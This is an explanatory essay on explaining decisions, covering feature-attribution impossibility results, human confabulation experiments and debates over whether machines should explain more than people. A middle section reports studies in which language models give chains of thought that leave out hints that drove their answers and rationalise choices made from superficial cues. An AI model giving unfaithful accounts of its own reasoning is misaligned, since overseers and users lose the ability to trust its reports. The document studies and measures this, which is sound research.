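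Many explanations of automated decisions score each input, such as an applicant's income, by how much it contributed to the output, without describing the network's circuits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on what such scores can show. "Feature" in this title means an input, not a pattern of activations.

Their theorem applies to scoring methods with two properties, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

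- The scores are complete, which means that they add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output.
- The scores are linear. If a model simply adds together a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem also assumes models so flexible that their behaviour around one case puts few limits on their behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this requirement. Under these conditions, someone who uses only the scores to infer how a model behaves near a particular case can do no better in the worst case than random guessing.

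An example with a single input shows why. Suppose two lenders' models score each applicant for approval based only on income, and incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 thousand dollars. Between 40 and 60 thousand, Model A's score rises by 0.01 for each extra thousand, and Model B's falls by 0.01. Outside this range, both models always give 0.475.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for an income of 50 thousand | 0.60 | 0.60 |
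| Average output | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Importance score for income | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Output for an income of 51 thousand | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Because the scores are complete, income must get a score of 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 in both models. An applicant can't tell from this score whether earning more would help, because a higher income would help with Model A and hurt with Model B. Any rule for interpreting the score gives the same advice for both models, so the advice is wrong for one of them. The second property extends the argument to models with many inputs.

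The theorem does not apply to simple linear models, in which an extra thousand dollars has the same effect at every income. It also does not apply to the slope of the output at the applicant's own income, because the slope is not a complete score. The slope is 0.01 for Model A and −0.01 for Model B, which correctly predicts the effect of a very small change. The most direct solution is to run the model again with an income of 51 thousand. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to test it, which can work better than more complicated scoring methods.

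Real lenders may rarely use a model that behaves like Model B, so importance scores can still be informative. But the scores alone can't show whether a particular model behaves that way. The theorem also applies when people use scores to check whether a model relies on something irrelevant, as ALVINN relied on the grass.

In a related preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when some inputs carry the same information. If a lender records income in both dollars and euros, for example, a model could use either one, and chance determines which ranks higher. The authors suggest averaging each input's scores across several models. They report that a computer has checked their proofs, which would show that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions suit real uses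 of rankings.

### Complete accounts and useful partial ones

Of the four claims, only incompressibility would rule out a complete account that a person could follow, and for large models the argument for it is plausible but unproven. The hardness results rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit, but someone could still find it by luck or insight. Non-uniqueness means that several explanations can pass the usual tests, so passing them does not make an explanation the only correct one. The theorem about importance scores applies to one family of methods and does not cover circuits.

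None of the four arguments rules out useful partial accounts. Even if no one can describe everything a lender's network has learned, an applicant can find out whether a higher income would change the decision, and an engineer can find and remove a dependence on something irrelevant. It is much harder to use partial accounts to guarantee that the network will never make a certain kind of mistake, because the mistake could come from a part they leave out.

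## Experiments on how well people and models explain their own decisions

Attribution graphs, influence functions and importance scores all help an outsider explain a model's decision. A simpler method is to ask the model why it made the decision, as one would ask a person. Both people and models usually give a fluent answer, but it may not be true.

To check a person's or model's explanation of a decision, an experimenter has to know at least one cause of that decision independently. Psychologists and AI researchers both do this by changing something that influences the decision, without drawing attention to it, and then seeing whether the explanation mentions it.

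Suppose 100 people choose between two wines, and 50 pick wine A. Another 100 choose between the same wines, but with wine A in a heavier bottle, and 70 pick it. The bottle probably accounts for about 20 of those choices. If all 70 people say they liked the taste and nobody mentions the bottle, about 20 of them have left out something that affected their choice. But we can't tell from the experiment which 20, and the taste may have mattered to them too.

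### Stockings and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the best-known experiment of this kind. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson had discovered the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

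They ran several other small studies, in some of which people made the opposite mistake and reported an influence that wasn't there.

| What varied | Effect on people's answers | What people said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Position of identical stockings | Right-most pair chosen almost four times as often as left-most | Nobody mentioned it |
| Word pairs memorised earlier, such as "ocean–moon" | Related answers, such as the detergent Tide, rose from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody mentioned it, though about a third accepted it when asked |
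| A passage about a baby's messy crib in an extract from a novel | None detectable | 86% said it increased the emotional impact |
| Noise from a power saw during a film | None detectable | 55% said it lowered at least one of their ratings |

People who named Tide said they chose it because it was the best-known detergent or because their mother used it. Others accepted that the word pairs had influenced them, but their reports were not much more accurate. For one target word, more than twice as many people reported an influence as the word pair had probably affected, while for another nobody reported any.

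Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by naming a plausible cause, based on general beliefs about what tends to influence people, rather than by observing the actual cause. The experiment with the novel provides some of the best evidence for this. Readers whose version left out the crib passage predicted almost the same effect as other readers reported after reading it. If those who read the passage had been observing their own reactions, they should have known more about its effect than people who could only guess.

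On this theory, people are right about their reasons when the true cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, but they identify it as a well-informed stranger would, without special access to their own minds.

Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. A participant who left out the hidden cause might still have named a more important one. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also tested only what people say seconds or minutes after a decision, not what they could report if they were interrupted during it or trained to observe their own thinking.

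### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about why they chose a pair. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch individual people in an error. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

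People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when switches they reported in an interview afterwards are included. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose than when they had two or five seconds, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces they spotted no more than 27% during the task. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews ruled out that people had noticed but were afraid to say so. In a later experiment with tastes and smells, people noticed no more than half of the switches, even when the two tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

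When people did not notice the switch, they explained a choice they had not made. Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some people referred to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one did something. Others still described their original choice, including one person who said "because she smiled" while holding a photograph of a woman with a solemn face.

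People can therefore give fluent reasons for a decision they never made, and the confidence and detail of an explanation are poor evidence that it is true. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical interpretation, that confabulation is normal and the claim that a report is truthful needs arguing for. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it gave people false evidence about what they had chosen, which rarely happens in daily life. A quick choice between two strangers' faces may also leave little to remember. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), a reply to critics, presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but no experimental programme had taken further.

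### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech. Each half controls the opposite hand and sees the opposite side of the visual field, so researchers can show a picture to the right half alone by flashing it briefly on the left. The patient can then point to a matching object with the left hand but cannot say what the picture was.

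The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the most famous of these tests in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). The left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken claw, and the right half saw a snow scene. When the patient chose matching cards, his right hand picked a chicken and his left hand picked a shovel. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux then asked him about the shovel. The left half, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow, but he answered without hesitating. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, he began with "Oh, that's simple." He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

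*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient known as P.S., who could read with the right half of his brain. When researchers showed that half the words "stand up", he stood. They asked him why, and he replied, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

These cases are stronger evidence than the stocking experiment in one respect, because the experimenter knows what caused a single action by a single person and knows that this information never reached the part of the brain that gave the explanation.

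Gazzaniga attributes such stories to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain that constantly looks for reasons, and he thinks everyone has one. He supports this with a guessing game. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. A player who always guesses "top" is right 80% of the time, but people look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time. Someone who guessed "top" at random on 80% of the turns would get the same score, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. When the halves of a split brain are tested separately, the right half simply chooses the top, while the left half tries to work out the sequence and always has a theory about it.

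But the left half had no information about the snow because a surgeon had cut the connection. In an intact brain, that information might have reached speech. The split-brain cases show that people can fill a gap in their self-knowledge without noticing it, but not how often ordinary people have such a gap. The patients are also few and unusual. Gazzaniga says his first three were not typical, because most people's right halves cannot handle rudimentary language. LeDoux and colleagues add that epilepsy may have reorganised some patients' brains before the operation.

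### Did the experiments ask the right question?

The psychologists Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed several areas of research and concluded that the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions was much weaker than most of their colleagues believed. They blame poor tests of awareness for this overestimate. They argue that a fair test requires asking people promptly about whatever drove their choice, with enough cues to help them remember and no motive to hide what they know.

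The stockings test may fail the first of these requirements. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people looked at the stockings from left to right and, out of a shopper's habit, held off choosing until they had seen the later ones. In that case, the immediate cause of a choice could have been that the last pair seemed at least as good as the one before, and position would have mattered only because it determined which pair came last. A shopper who said that the pair felt softer might have correctly reported the comparison without knowing why it came out that way.

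*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that researchers have confused a mental process with its causes, and that introspection only ever gave access to the process. This defends introspection but limits what a self-report can explain. For example, customers may accurately describe how the stockings felt, but their descriptions won't tell a shop manager why the right-hand pair sells best.

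Other psychologists accepted only part of the criticism. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that many awareness tests were poor, but thought the review understated the evidence. They argued that, given how the mind is organised, people can probably use some information without being able to report it. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that research had not established an intelligent unconscious with a significant role in decisions, but worried that careless readers would conclude that unconscious influences don't exist. In their response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell said that many commentators had offered further support for their position.

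### When people get their reasons right

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate people are about an ordinary decision with several known considerations, which none of the experiments above did. It compared how much weight people said they gave each consideration with the weights their choices revealed.

Suppose one home scores 8 out of 10 for size and 3 for quiet, and another scores 5 and 7. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.8 and quiet a weight of 0.2 values the homes at 7.0 and 5.4, and chooses the larger one. Someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values them at 4.5 and 6.4, and chooses the quieter one. Given enough of a person's choices, a computer can estimate which weights fit those choices best.

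In Morris and colleagues' experiments, each person made 100 choices between homes or between films that differed in nine attributes, and then reported the weights they thought they had given each attribute. The researchers calculated the correlation between these reported weights and the weights revealed by the person's choices. They also asked people what method they had used, such as looking at only one attribute. One person in six would have reported the right method by guessing.

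| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Around half of the people in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the others were also quite accurate. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that earlier studies usually found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70 among different measures of the weights people give to attributes. Morris and colleagues think earlier researchers underestimated people by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40% of their own participants did.

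The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation in the home studies, and their average prediction was 0.44. Only three experts predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior professors were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts did much better on the choice of method, predicting that 36% of people would report it correctly.

Accurate reports alone don't refute Nisbett and Wilson, who expected people to be right about obvious and plausible causes. Morris and colleagues therefore tested whether a stranger could do equally well. They showed each of several hundred observers all of one participant's choices, and paid the observers according to how accurately they described that person's weights. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than that of the participants,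 who weren't paid for accuracy.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory doesn't easily explain this advantage, because the observers had the same general beliefs about homes and films and had seen the same choices. The participants probably didn't rely on private theories about themselves either, such as a city dweller's belief that she cares less than most people about space, because observers with a similar background should then have guessed better, and they did not. The participants were most likely directly aware of how they had chosen, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

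The conditions favoured accurate answers, because the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They later asked only about attributes that had been on display, not about influences such as a home's position on the screen. Accuracy also varied between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including how good people said they were at introspection, predicted it.

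Both sets of findings can be true. People usually know which of the considerations in front of them mattered most, particularly if they decide deliberately and someone asks soon afterwards. They are much less reliable about causes they would never think of as reasons, such as the position of an object or a word they learned earlier. For example, Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses were present. The participants denied that the other people had influenced them, however the researchers put the question.

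### Hints that models leave out

Nisbett and Wilson's theory of how people explain themselves also fits the false account that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave after adding 36 and 59, when it described how people usually add. But language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can help produce the answer, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it generates the next ones, so it is more like a person thinking aloud than a shopper explaining a purchase.

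In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether the reasoning that language models write out mentions what influenced their answers. Their prompts began with several solved multiple-choice questions. In one version, they reordered the options so that every right answer was "(A)". The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then tended to choose "(A)" for the new question, even when it was wrong. They wrote plausible arguments for that choice that almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, biasing the prompt in this or similar ways lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

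In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then let the model finish. The models could often still reach the right answer, which suggests that they did not depend on every step they had written. These two kinds of test can disagree, because a model might follow its written argument closely, and so pass Lanham's test, but leave out the hint that led it to choose that argument.

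Developers have since trained reasoning models to think at length before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of them questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint made the models switch to the answer it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

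Other tests of DeepSeek-R1 produced very different figures. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the model has to address a harmful hint because it conflicts with the model's own working, whereas a helpful hint needs no discussion. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32b and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were much more faithful than similar models that did not reason at length, but that experiment used only one kind of hint, in which the user appears to favour an answer.

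A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how honest a model's reasoning is in general. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. All these figures are for models that developers have since replaced, so the results may not apply to current models.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say in one conversation that river A is longer than river B and in another that B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Both arguments can look sensible, but something other than the rivers' lengths must have influenced at least one of the answers. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

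A model's reasoning can leave something out, and so can its final answer, which is often all that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning and final answers of open models and finds that the two can differ in faithfulness.

### Asking models about their own weights and states

Hints test whether a model mentions an outside influence. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether a model can describe its own way of deciding, with a method close to that of Morris and colleagues. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it learned from examples to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays. The examples followed randomly generated preferences, so the model might learn to care far more about natural light than about quiet. (These preferences are "weights" in the same sense as a home buyer's, and not the connection strengths inside the network.)

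When asked how much weight they gave each attribute, the models gave fairly accurate numbers. Because the preferences were random, the models could not have got these numbers from general knowledge about what people want in a flat. Further training on describing their decisions made their reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to decisions the models had not learned in this way.

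These results show that a model can sometimes describe its own decisions correctly, but they do not show how it does so. It might work out what it would choose in a few imagined cases and infer its preferences from those, much as an observer would infer them from a participant's choices. A comparison with outside observers, like the one Morris and colleagues made, would help distinguish this kind of inference from more direct access to the preferences.

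In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic ran an experiment that made it harder for a model to answer by inference. He recorded the pattern of activations that represented a concept, then added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and injection strength. It sometimes reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

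The model failed in most trials, and a pattern that a researcher inserts may differ from the states that arise when a model works on a problem. The result is better evidence that models can make such reports than that users can rely on them. It gives no evidence, for example, that the model could have reported the two paths Haiku used to add 36 and 59.

### What can be done with a model but not with a person

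Both people and models can explain a decision fluently while leaving out one of its causes, and a confident or detailed explanation can still be wrong. Researchers can check a model's explanation much better than a person's, because they can run the model again with one thing changed.

Suppose a model chooses option B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint, and in 85 of 100 runs when the prompt includes a hint that B is right. The hint probably accounts for 65 of those 85 answers. If 34 of the 85 chains of thought mention the hint, then between 22% and 52% of the 65 do, depending on how many of the mentions come from the 20 runs that would have ended in B anyway. As with the shoppers, the totals don't show which individual choices were influenced.

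Researchers can largely find out what a model would have answered without a hint. The program uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and a researcher who controls it can remove the hint and keep those numbers the same, so the two runs differ only in the hint. Psychologists can't repeat a shopper's choice with the stockings rearranged but the shopper's memories and mood unchanged. They have to compare different people, or test the same person again after the first test has changed what that person knows. In the face experiment, for example, people became suspicious once they had noticed a switch, so Johansson and colleagues also calculated detection rates without those people's later trials.

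Rerunning a model tests only causes that someone has thought of, but researchers can also look inside the model for others. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares a model's written reasoning with attribution graphs. Drawing a full graph for a long chain of thought would take too much computing, so the program first selects a few words in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. It then draws a small graph around these words, and a second network compresses each graph into a list of numbers.

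The program uses these lists to build one diagram of how the sentences relate to each other according to the graphs. It builds another from the model's activations as the model processes the sentences. The more the two diagrams differ, the more likely the program rates the reasoning to be unfaithful. Shen and colleagues report that the program did better than existing detectors on four sets of examples.

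The score does not show which cause the reasoning left out, and the graphs have the same gaps as those for Haiku. The labels used to judge such detectors are also uncertain, because they come from visible signs of unfaithfulness rather than a complete record of how the model reached its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites a similar objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that tests of explanations in general measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other rather than how it works inside.

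Researchers have no detector of this kind for people, not even an imperfect one. Brain scans can show which regions are active, but nobody can read the strengths of all the connections in a shopper's brain or replace one activation with another to see whether she still prefers the right-hand pair. The split-brain tests came closest to isolating what the speaking part of a person knew, and they were possible only because surgeons had already cut the connection between the hemispheres for medical reasons.

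## Whether machines should have to explain more than people do

When a bank officer refuses a loan, the applicant expects a reason, such as an income too low for the repayments, but not a record of the officer's brain activity. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that demanding the equivalent record from a machine is a double standard. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but don't think it should cover the machine's inner workings.

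Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces that argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent. Hill attacks the second premise, and other critics attack the first.

### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain what something does. From the physical stance, we explain it by physics and chemistry, from the design stance by its parts and how they work together, and from the intentional stance by its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, that intentional explanation is all her friends want. A list of her brain states would not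 help them, even if someone could produce one.

According to Zerilli and colleagues, judges and officials also explain their decisions at this level, and nobody has ever required more of them. In 2018, however, a UK House of Lords committee recommended that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life be used unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that the rule would keep the most accurate systems out of medicine, law and finance, even though human experts in those fields can't meet it either.

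Their evidence that human decisions are opaque includes the courts, which have unusually strict rules about giving reasons. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search for a precedent to support it. Judges also decide which witnesses to believe, partly from how the witnesses behave in court, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn those findings. These examples add to the psychological experiments in which people left out or invented causes of their choices.

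For machines, Zerilli and colleagues recommend explanations like those Binns and colleagues drafted for a car insurer. The insurer could tell a driver which factors raised or lowered her predicted risk, or describe a similar customer who later had an accident. It could also tell her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. These examples mostly fit one of the four senses of explanation, identifying the inputs that mattered, and they do so in a form that can serve as a justification.

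This is a reasonable account of what a driver needs, but it leaves open whether the explanation is faithful to the model. The statement about night driving is useful only if the model would have given her the cheapest rate, and someone has to run the model to find out.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine provides a second argument against requiring machines to explain how they reached a decision. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good evidence that both drugs worked, and waiting for a theory would have left patients worse off.

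Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate. On this view, a hospital should choose the diagnostic system that is most accurate in tests, even if the reasoning of a less accurate one is easier to follow.

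The same argument implies that developers should test each system on the exact task it will perform. In a well-known case, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction matched the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who could safely go home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

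Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma. Defenders of accuracy reply, correctly, that the network was right about deaths under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. Its predictions would have looked correct when tested against old records, but a trial in which doctors followed its advice could have revealed the danger. Someone reading a legible model could have spotted the problem before any patient took part in a trial.

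The comparison with drugs has another limit. A trial shows that a treatment helps patients on average, and a patient with a headache rarely needs to dispute the prescription. But a person refused parole may want to show that the system used a wrong date of birth or counted an offence twice. The system's average accuracy doesn't help them do that, and they need to know which inputs it used.

### When engineers need the mechanism

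Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a stricter standard for machines in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The plane, a Boeing 737 Max, had an automatic stability system that relied heavily on one sensor to measure the plane's angle. When the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down.

From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That account is accurate but incomplete, and it would not have helped anyone prevent another crash. To prevent one, investigators had to know that a single faulty sensor could produce the false "belief", which is a fact about the design.

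Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. If someone with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities involuntarily, we explain it by the disorder and not by a wish to offend. The difference between people and machines is practical, because researchers can seldom trace a person's decision to the brain's wiring or easily change that wiring, but engineers can inspect and change a program. They argue that this control makes people more responsible for what a program does than for what another person does. They reason that since everyone agrees decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical, and machines can be made more transparent than people, machines should meet a higher standard by default.

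This is a good answer to the second premise. Even if people and machines were equally opaque today, that wouldn't mean we should ask the same of both, because we can do more to make machines less opaque. Zerilli and colleagues also allow for exceptions, and think a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

The aircraft example proves less about neural networks, however, because the stability system was conventional software. Engineers had written its rules, so investigators could find the fault in them. Pomerleau knew his neural network's design, including its architecture and training method, but did not know that it was steering by the grass.

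Günther and Kasirzadeh also describe what they call proper black boxes, whose internal quantities have no equivalent in ordinary beliefs. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures with 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀. One quantity that decides its answer might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Nobody could translate this quantity into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A simpler program might find an approximate translation, but nobody can check whether it is faithful without knowing what the original quantity represents. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to explain such a network at the level of its design.

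However, a full list of calculations would not help, and an attribution graph would be incomplete. The argument therefore supports requiring developers to investigate their systems, but does not show that they could always produce an explanation if legally required to. It is also uncertain how many quantities cannot be put into words, since researchers have found recognisable features in language models whose individual units looked meaningless.

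### Do people keep to the reasons they give?

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, challenges the first premise. He accepts that people often get the causes of their decisions wrong, but argues that giving a reason commits them to acting on it. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. This gives her a motive to count lack of experience against later applicants, even if it was not what decided the first case. Giving the reason therefore makes her decisions easier for other people to predict.

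Programs that explain a black box's decisions usually do not change how it makes them. One of the best known, LIME, slightly changes the inputs of one case, records how the black box responds, and fits a simple formula to the responses near that case. It then lists the most important inputs in the formula. The black box does not use the formula, so its later decisions are the same as they would have been without the explanation.

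Peters gives the example of a system that predicts whether a released prisoner will offend again. Age and ethnicity are correlated in its training records. The system uses ethnicity, but the program that explains its decisions reports age. Because of the correlation, someone could use the report to predict many of the system's decisions correctly, and the error would persist until a programmer found it. A human official who gave age as the reason would be under pressure to actually base decisions on age.

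Some of his evidence comes from follow-ups to the experiments with switched photographs. When people later chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had first rejected and then defended. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement, then made it look as if they had rated the opposite one. Many did not notice and argued for the view they had not expressed. A week later their attitudes were still closer to that view, especially if they had given reasons for it.

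These results support the claim that giving reasons shapes what people do next. They are less reassuring about transparency, because the stated reasons committed people to a preference that the experimenter had invented. The effect also comes too late for the person already affected. If the recruiter rejected the first applicant because of his accent but told him it was his experience, that explanation is still false even if she judges later applicants consistently by experience.

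Peters also argues that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, which suggests that most keep to their reasons. This is weak evidence, because a rejected applicant usually has no other decision to compare with their own. His case is stronger for courts and hospitals, where colleagues and published records make inconsistency easier to detect. He does not claim that people are more transparent overall, and says he knows of no study that has compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

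The contrast is also less sharp for language models than for the systems Peters discusses. The reasons a language model gives can influence what it writes later in the same conversation, but not in a new conversation that has no record of them.

### Models that are legible from the start

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can read directly instead of black boxes, with or without approximate explanations. An explanation that matched a black box completely would be the same model in another form and would make the black box unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong about some cases. If an explanation program agrees with a lender's model on 9,000 of 10,000 applications, then for each of the other 1,000 it explains a decision that the model did not make. Even when the two agree, they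 may do so for different reasons, as with age and ethnicity in the prison example.

One of Rudin's examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret. Researchers found that a short list of rules was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
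- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check the result in seconds and point out a wrong age or number of offences. He can also object to the rules, for example because they treat young men more harshly than young women, and a judge would know what he was objecting to.

The usual reply is that legible models are less accurate. Thomson, van Stein and colleagues treat this trade-off as a general fact in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*, and suggest that opacity may be intrinsic to intelligent decision-making. Rudin disputes the trade-off. Her case is strongest where decisions rely on records with a modest number of meaningful entries, such as age and previous offences, as most decisions about bail and loans do. It is weaker for language, where no short list of rules comes close to what large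 networks can do, and where a model with a legible final layer still leaves most of its computation unexplained.

Medical systems fall between these cases, because many of them work from images. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate together, and help doctors justify decisions made with AI advice. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction makes sense, because a doctor who can check the advice against other evidence has some protection against a bad recommendation.

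Rudin's proposal also changes the debate about double standards. If a model that people can understand is as accurate as a black box, the public loses nothing by its use, and it doesn't matter whether human decisions are equally opaque. A lender that prefers the black box would then have to show that it is meaningfully more accurate. The House of Lords committee went further by accepting a loss of accuracy, and that position is harder to defend where a wrong decision can kill someone.

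### One model and a million decisions

A single model can decide far more cases than any official. Suppose 500 loan officers each handle 2,000 applications a year. If prejudice leads one of them to refuse one applicant in fifty unfairly, he harms 40 people a year. A model with the same fault that handles all million applications harms 20,000. Many of the people the officer refused could have got a loan from one of his colleagues, but the model will refuse the same person every time.

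Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people, such as heads of government and supreme court judges, also make decisions that affect millions. They add that decisions with greater consequences need closer scrutiny, whether a person or a machine makes them. For important decisions, they recommend regular independent reviews of performance as well as initial approval. For something like a music recommendation, initial approval may be enough.

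The principle is consistent, but one consequence works against their broader argument. Under their rule, the lender's model should be compared with a supreme court, not a loan officer. Supreme courts hear arguments in public and publish long written reasons, which lawyers then analyze in detail. So a widely used model ought to face much closer examination than the individual officials it replaces, even without a special rule for machines.

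Wide use also makes that examination cheaper per application. If a thorough investigation of the model costs a million dollars, that is one dollar for each application in the example. Nobody could spend a million dollars investigating each of 500 loan officers.

Another argument for a stricter standard is that a machine can't be fined or dismissed. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such penalties because, unlike machines, they have motives to behave badly. A lending model may have no such motives, but the company that sells it does, including a motive to keep the model's weaknesses secret.

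### What the public wants

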